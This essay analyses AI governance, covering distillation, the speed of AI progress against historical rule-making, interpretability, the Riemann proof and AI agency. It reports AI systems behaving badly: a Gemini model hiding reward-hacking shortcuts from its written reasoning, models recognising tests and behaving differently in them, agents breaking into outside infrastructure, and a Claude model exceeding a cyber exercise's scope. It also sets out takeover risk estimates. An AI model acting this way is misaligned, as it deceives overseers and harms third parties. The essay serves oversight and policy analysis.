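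Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But nobody can withdraw published weights, and the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open ones. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of open models has to act before publication, and for Chinese models that requires China's cooperation.

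### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends that model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling other companies' models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) describes millions of requests, many of them sent through resellers who hide the customer's location. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general, but consider it the core of these companies' strategy. They accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

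The Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's improvement to its own new architecture. She Zongming adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend entirely on distillation, but the company could have collected the data earlier or got around the defences. The new architecture and distillation could also both have contributed, since a new architecture still needs training data.

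Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation is not illegal and could make American limits on chip sales less effective. The limits would still have some effect, because a developer that uses distillation still needs chips to train and run its own model.

One of the agencies' recommendations resembles export-grade encryption. American companies would subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

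### Keeping a mathematical discovery secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

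In 1977 the NSA pressured researchers who wanted to publish, but this time the discoverers chose secrecy themselves. They need it only until people have replaced the weak systems. Similarly, computer security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw and wait for a fix before they publish.

However, secrecy has often failed to stop others from making the same mathematical discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the method behind RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently in 1977. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could do the same. Rivals also learn from the announcement itself that there is something to find.

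Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it also implies that the weaknesses may not stay secret. If a rival were three months behind, it could find them before the two companies had finished moving their own systems, and many other organisations will take longer. The rival may be more than three months behind, because the models that made the discoveries were ahead of any in Raschka's comparison.

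New standards also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not just digital signatures, an eavesdropper who stores today's traffic could read it once the method becomes known.

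## Whether AI moves too fast for the same methods

The US government spent more than twenty years defending and finally loosening its controls on encryption, and many people doubt that regulators will have that long with AI. The journalist Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, points out that legislators are still working out whether to regulate social media, twenty years after Facebook opened to the public. He blames this partly on ignorance and cites 2008, when few British MPs understood the financial derivatives that had crashed the economy and nearly all the experts worked at the failing firms.

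A fast technology is still governable if governments respond faster. Their response time has three parts:

response time = time to notice + time to agree + time to act

The objection to the historical analogies is that AI will change so much during the response time that the response no longer works.

Nuclear weapons also improved quickly. The Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima less than nine years earlier, a doubling every ten months. The increase in power didn't defeat later inspections, because even a hydrogen bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material to set it off. By contrast, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

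### How long past rules took

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each task by how long a human professional needs to complete it. It found that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. The last column of the table converts each historical delay into doublings at that rate, as a rough comparison with the pace of AI.

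| From | To | Time taken | AI doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, 1938 | First bomb test, 1945 | 6 years 7 months | 11 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Founding of the IAEA, 1957 | 12 years | 21 |
| Founding of the IAEA, 1957 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | 12 years 7 months | 22 |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years | 10 |
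| Gene splicing in bacteria, 1973 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 3 years | 5 |
| Gene splicing in bacteria, 1973 | Voluntary pause, 1974 | 1 year | 2 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 year | 2 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Power companies' own inspection body, December 1979 | 9 months | 1 |

Twenty-one doublings would turn a one-hour task into about 1,000 years of full-time work. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, but a treaty that took as long to create as the IAEA would apply to systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

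The rules that came six years or more after a danger appeared all required agreement among many governments. The quick rules came from people who already had power over those who had to comply, or from groups whose members shared the risk. The NIH could withhold grants, for instance, and Congress was legislating for a bomb programme that the government owned. The objection that AI moves too fast is therefore much stronger against an AI treaty than against a national law.

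The table makes the slow cases look faster than they were, because it measures from when people discovered the problem. Iraq had been hiding its enrichment work for years before it was discovered in 1991. Some agreements also look quicker than they were. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been negotiating since 1958.

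### What the AI scores measure

| Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5 per cent, October 2025 | 41.3 per cent, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1 per cent, March 2026 | 70.3 per cent (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 79 per cent (Claude Fable 5.2), November 2026 |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours, completed unaided | 23 per cent, March 2026 | 46 per cent, October 2026 |

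Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The later figure, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is for Fable 5.2 at high effort. In the same table, the company's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each score about 21 per cent. The index is the closest of the three to ordinary paid work, but it leaves out jobs that require working with a client or a team over time.

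The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what to do in small, unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all of them when the test came out. Results depend heavily on the software around the model, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Learning in these environments may not carry over to messier ones.

OpenAI's figures cover real research assignments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours also rose, from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the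 rise may not reflect ability alone.

Test designers usually pick problems just beyond the abilities of current models, so a score is likely to start near zero and then climb steeply. The three scores show how soon a fixed standard goes out of date, though none of them measures how much harm a model could do or how likely it is to escape control. A rule written in March 2026 for any model scoring above 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered no models that month and the leading ones by November.

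### AI that speeds up AI research

All these trends could get steeper if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

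*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour would have to increase for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so tripling the rate of discovery takes more than three times the labour. If chips and labour matter equally, it takes three squared, or nine, times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

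Better AI could then make research faster still, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had argued in September that the feedback is much too weak for that, and would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model, where each unit of progress causes r units of further progress, AI's help changes the pace like this:

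new pace = old pace ÷ (1 − r)

Like the multiplication factor k in Fermi's reactor, r must reach 1 for the process to run away. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster. A doubling caused entirely by AI needs an r of 0.5. METR's result therefore suggests that Naam's figure was too low, at least for Anthropic. But at 0.5 progress would settle at twice its old pace, and an explosion would require r to rise further. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

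Those redactions also make it harder for governments to notice an acceleration in time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The clearest signs of acceleration are in models the public can't use, and Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

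Even the outsiders with access were months behind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although Anthropic cooperated, METR did not publish the review until 5 November, nearly four months later.

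### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings and later led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge and a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Christiano puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

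Speaking as a private citizen in an interview, Paul Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He doubted that companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough for them to notice when things started to go wrong.

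These numbers are an expert's judgement, with no calculation for outsiders to check, as there was when Livermore checked LA-602. Christiano knows the subject unusually well, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the stage, also said superintelligence was closer than he had believed. Other experts put the risk far lower. But even if a government doesn't accept the coin flip, a modest chance that Christiano is right about the next three years is enough to make a method that takes twelve inadequate on its own. Even the three years from gene splicing to the NIH guidelines would use up the whole period.

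### Reasons to expect more time

The bomb also arrived quickly. Physicists went from discovering fission to testing a weapon in under seven years, and the American monopoly lasted only four. The main treaty took another two decades, during which the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built bombs, and the superpowers built thousands. Humanity survived that delay partly because each new country needed years to make its own fissile material. But by Raschka's measure, an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, now matches the best public closed model after about three months.

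In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already argued, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in safety-critical fields AI's use lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, governments have much more time to deal with job losses or bad medical advice than benchmark scores suggest.

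Adoption is much faster inside the AI companies, where the acceleration would happen, and a hospital's caution about new software doesn't slow it. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September, though some of that increase came from a shift to more expensive models.

Kapoor and colleagues' better argument against rapid self-improvement is that most evaluations use tasks with answers that are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. OpenAI similarly concedes in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. People there still choose the research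 priorities and judge the results. The company nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Physical limits help too. Nobody can build a large data centre in a few weeks, which slows the growth of training compute and limits how many experiments researchers can run. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so limits on construction would leave much of that acceleration unaffected.

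Developers can also slow down on purpose. On 20 July OpenAI shut down part of its training system after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. One kind of training on its newest models stayed paused for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist has said he hopes for a broader slowdown. In their July letter, the employees asked for the tools to carry one out.

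Halving the speed of AI development would help as much as halving the response time. The pauses so far have been much shorter than any delay in the historical table, and even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes between generations would be shorter, though several such waits would add up.

Christiano would first have AI companies stop developing better algorithms. "I think they should stop that right now", he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He wants the pause to last until the companies can protect their weights and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would also keep limits on compute useful for longer.

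### Methods that depend on accidents

Some of the most admired safety methods took decades to develop because people had to learn from failures. Nuclear engineers learned the danger of shared cables from the fire at Browns Ferry, and nuclear inspectors got stronger powers after Iraq deceived them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among frontier developers to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives and owe much to earlier fires. This kind of learning works when each accident is survivable and the next building resembles the last one. An AI accident in spring may reveal little about the models of the following autumn, and after an AI takeover, nobody would be able to revise the standards.

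Other methods need much less experience. Congress could have separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation at the start, since the conflict of interest was obvious without an accident. A chip registry needs serial numbers and honest sales records. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst plausible reaction rate because nobody had measured the real one. A single government could require all of these methods for AI in months, although a worldwide registry would need other countries to join.

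Whether rules start strict or loose also determines whom delay harms. Biologists began with strict containment in the 1970s and relaxed it as evidence came in, so slow committees mostly held up useful research. Holding back a useful technology can also cause deaths, as coal smoke did after Germany closed its reactors. When rules start loose, slow committees leave people exposed to the danger. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July 2026 but will not require independent audits until 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

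## Opacity, lost understanding and machines that act

Extra time before the next AI model is useful only if developers can use it to find out whether the current one is safe. Critics of the historical analogies doubt that developers can do this, and often give several reasons without separating them. One is that AI is opaque, meaning that its makers can't explain or predict its behaviour from its internal workings. Another is that it may produce knowledge that no human understands. They also point out that AI agents act, whereas a bomb does nothing until someone uses it.

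A technology can have one of these features without the others. For about seventy years nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain, but aspirin has no ability to plan. A thermostat acts without human approval, but most people can understand how it works.

### What researchers can see inside a model

An engineer who designs a reactor decides what each valve is for. AI developers choose the structure of the network, the training data and what counts as a good answer, but not the individual weights. Nobody decided that a particular weight should help with French grammar, and most weights affect many unrelated tasks. When a model does something wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer trains it further, which may change other behaviour as well.

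Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out afterwards what the parts do. One common method goes like this:

1. They record the numbers inside the model while it processes a large amount of text.
2. They train a second, simpler network to rebuild those numbers out of a long list of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time.
3. They look at which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents.
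4. They strengthen or suppress the feature and check whether the model's output changes as they expected.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature in a language model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. The next year, another team there traced how a model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the standard school method. The team could satisfactorily explain the model's processing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analyzing even a short prompt could take hours.

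These methods can find a fault that someone has planted. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is a good reason to give inspectors full access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and an inspector who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't conclude that it has no hidden fault. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' tests.

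### Google's accidental experiment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than searching for features. The reasoning is useful evidence, but developers can spoil it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalised a model for finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

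The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the relevant terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

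In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

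Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots. Those who expect a fine for admitting a mistake have a reason to keep quiet, so since 1976 the US government has generally waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA. The lesson transfers fairly well to AI because training reinforces whichever habits score best, so a model can learn to hide things without deciding to.

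Written reasoning may also become less reliable for other reasons. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not exist yet.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or habits that their developers did not intend. It judged the risk to be low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the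 assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

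The structure of the assessment helps explain their doubts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four separate arguments against severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained its current models, and tests of those models' behaviour. Each argument makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the company concludes that it is "very unlikely".

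Combining arguments in this way works well if they fail independently. If each of the four has a 1 in 5 chance of missing a serious problem, all four would miss it one time in 625. But if there is also a 1 in 50 chance of a shared mistake that defeats all of them, such as a wrong idea of what misalignment looks like, the chance of missing the problem rises to about 1 in 46. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty with backup systems, as the cable fire at Browns Ferry showed, but they have a list of the cables, while AI developers have no comparable list of the assumptions their arguments share.

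### Drugs without a known mechanism

People who think opacity is a weak objection often point to medicine. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they cause unconsciousness. Regulators approve a drug when trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, whether or not anyone knows its mechanism. On this view, developers could test an AI model thoroughly and leave the study of its inner workings to researchers.

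Trials can set an upper limit on a risk even without a theory. The formula for years without nuclear war, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a useful rule:

highest plausible risk ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

If no patient in 3,000 has liver failure caused by a drug, the drug probably causes it in fewer than one patient in 1,000. The same reasoning would apply to 3,000 test runs of an AI model if the runs resembled how the model was later used.

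But an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because someone is testing it. If a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 of the 3,000 runs are informative, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Developers don't know what percentage of tests a model recognises. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and in March METR (2026) had raised a similar worry about the company's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

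Cars are a better comparison than drugs here. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust from moving cars. AI developers can likewise study models in ordinary use, which gives more trustworthy results than an obvious test. But investigators could eventually find Volkswagen's deceptive software because engineers had written it, and nobody would have written the deceptive behaviour in an AI model.

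Interpretability could make the comparison with drugs more accurate. In 2025 Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. If researchers could reliably remove this recognition, test results would be more informative, but they would still need a way to confirm that they had removed all of it.

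Drug regulators can also recover from some mistakes. A harmful drug injures patients one at a time, and the regulator can withdraw it once doctors notice. This is roughly true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less true of a model with published weights, or of one that could do irreversible damage the first time it misbehaves.

### A proof that nobody had understood

Even a perfectly obedient AI might leave people with knowledge they can't follow. The clearest case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026.

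Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a particular function, the zeta function, equals zero, and states that all of them except one well-understood set lie on a single line. Their positions govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a standard formula that estimates how many primes there are below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657:

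error in the estimate < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is 38,263 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at this size can't exceed about 1.1 million.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the community that maintains Lean, together with the one behind Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it:

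1. *Is the statement right?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have chosen an easier one.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. *Is every step valid?* Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one.

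Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran some of the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as he notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers are ordinary programs that don't depend on Claude, and other people ran them too, so the results don't rely on Claude judging its own work.

The proof was checked before anyone understood it. KIberblick reported on 22 November that nobody had understood it yet. Alpöge did not publish an explanation in English. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first joked that one would run to over 250,000 pages, then gave the real length as 60,000. He also guessed that most of it was unnecessary. If he is right, much of the difficulty in understanding the proof comes from unnecessary material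 rather than from mathematics beyond human reach.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, calls Anthropic's result historic but has not paid. Its rules require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof, so machine checking alone is not enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

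Mathematicians have dealt with opaque results before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could by hand. Some mathematicians disliked the proof because it didn't explain much. Nobody has found a short one since, and mathematics has done well without it. But that proof was a rare exception, whereas OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

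### Knowing that, knowing why and knowing what for

Complaints about lost understanding are hard to assess without identifying what kind of knowledge is missing. People may know that a result is true but not why, and knowing why may not help them foresee its uses.

| Result | Did people know it was true? | Did they know why? | Did they foresee its main uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number theory behind RSA encryption, in 1940 | Yes | Yes | No |
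| Aspirin relieves pain, in 1900 | Yes | No | Some, but not the prevention of heart attacks |
| The Riemann hypothesis, in late November 2026 | Yes | Not yet | Many in mathematics, but not those of the proof's methods |

In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or seemed likely to for many years. Hardy understood number theory about as well as anyone alive, yet within forty years the NSA was trying to restrict encryption based on it. Experts have never been able to reliably foresee how a discovery will be used, so their inability to do so is not new.

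Williams notes that mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, and that hundreds of papers and books explored its consequences before there was a proof. The method of proof is the unknown part. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems because solving them probably requires a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old ones. If Claude found such a connection, someone has to extract it from the code before people can judge where else it might be useful, though another AI could perhaps use it sooner.

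### Whether machine checking keeps people in control

Machine checking lets people control what they accept as true without trusting Claude, or even understanding it, because a comparatively simple program will reject an invalid step. Engineers can also use it outside pure mathematics. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required. An AI could write both a program and a proof of this kind, and the buyer would only have to check the proof.

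But someone still has to write down the right statement to prove. Mathlib had a precise definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it. Nobody has a similarly precise definition of "this model will not escape human control". It would have to describe the model, its users and much of the outside world. A mistake in that description would pass every check, just as the omission in the Castle Bravo calculation would have.

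Checking that a result is correct also doesn't control what people do with it. If an AI finds a way to break a widely used form of encryption, a proof that the method works makes the discovery more dangerous. A system could also have almost any aims and still produce a valid proof.

Losing understanding matters most if AI takes over the research that improves AI. A company could accept a new training method because it raises scores, even if none of its staff can explain why it works. Physicists could check relativity because they could follow the theory and derive a number to test. A manager who can't follow an AI's research can still reject it, but has lost most of the grounds for doing so.

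Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the proof is a different kind of warning. Williams quotes him comparing the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. The comparison is apt because an enrichment plant that has reached 15 per cent has done more than four fifths of the work needed for weapons-grade material, though the uranium still can't make a practical bomb. But physicists can calculate the remaining work because enrichment is measured on a single scale. Williams points out that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, in which case the proof is little evidence of how close AI is to superintelligence.

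### Bombs don't choose their targets

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI differs from every earlier technology because it can make decisions by itself, while knives and bombs don't decide whom to kill. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, applies this to nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A nuclear weapon, he writes, "is ultimately an instrument rather than an agent". It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, but he expects superintelligence to be able to do all three.

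Some older weapons act without an order. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, which is one reason more than 160 countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Germs copy themselves and evolve. But a mine can do only one thing, and a germ doesn't work out how to reach a goal. An AI agent given a goal chooses its own steps, including steps its user would have forbidden.

This already happens on a small scale. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent. It is also specific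 to that exercise, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases.

Human control is harder to arrange for AI agents than for missiles. A nuclear launch system has to protect one valid order. An agent may turn a single instruction into 1,000 actions. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one the user would forbid, about one task in ten will include at least one such action. A person who spent ten seconds approving each action would need nearly three hours per task, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

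### The case that AI can remain a tool

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They don't think keeping control requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

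Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing a system's ability from its power. A system can be extremely good at a task without having the money, access or authority to affect much, and people decide how much of those to give it. Companies can restrict a system's access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to stop it. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since a system that ignores instructions is a poor product. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as many factory workers came to supervise machines instead of doing the work by hand.

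The argument is persuasive for an ordinary business that buys an AI system to process invoices. It is weaker for frontier developers, which give their agents wide access to make them more useful for research. The commercial incentive also applies only to failures that customers notice and suffer from, whereas the July break-in mostly harmed a different company.

Supporters of the tool view can reply that such incidents are failures of set-up. Anthropic once made this argument. Mowshowitz reports criticism of a letter in which the company told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Both explanations can be partly true, because a badly arranged test gives the model an opportunity to hack outsiders, and the model's habits determine whether it does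 so.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagined an AI that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing equipment to do it. Claude has now helped prove the hypothesis without doing anything like that, which counts a little in favour of the tool view. But Claude worked with a mathematician, and because it couldn't have seized much more computing power, the case doesn't show whether it would have.

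Better evidence would come from following the same kinds of incident over several generations of models.

| Evidence | Expected if AI remains a tool | Expected if AI is becoming an actor |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions per 1,000 similar tasks | Fall as developers fix instructions and limit access | Stay level or rise as models improve |
| Pattern of the actions | Depends on the particular set-up | Serves the same aim in unrelated settings |
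| Effect of corrective training | The behaviour disappears in real use too | It disappears mainly where the model recognises a test |
| Attempts to shut the system down | It stops, even in the middle of a task | It often works around them |

Companies could start collecting the first kind of evidence now by counting tasks as well as incidents. A rise in incidents alone would prove little, because people are using far more agents. Evidence about corrective training is harder to get, because it requires knowing when a model recognises a test. Opacity therefore makes the dispute about agency harder to settle.

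Years without a catastrophe would not settle the question either. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, today's models have not yet seriously tested Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control.
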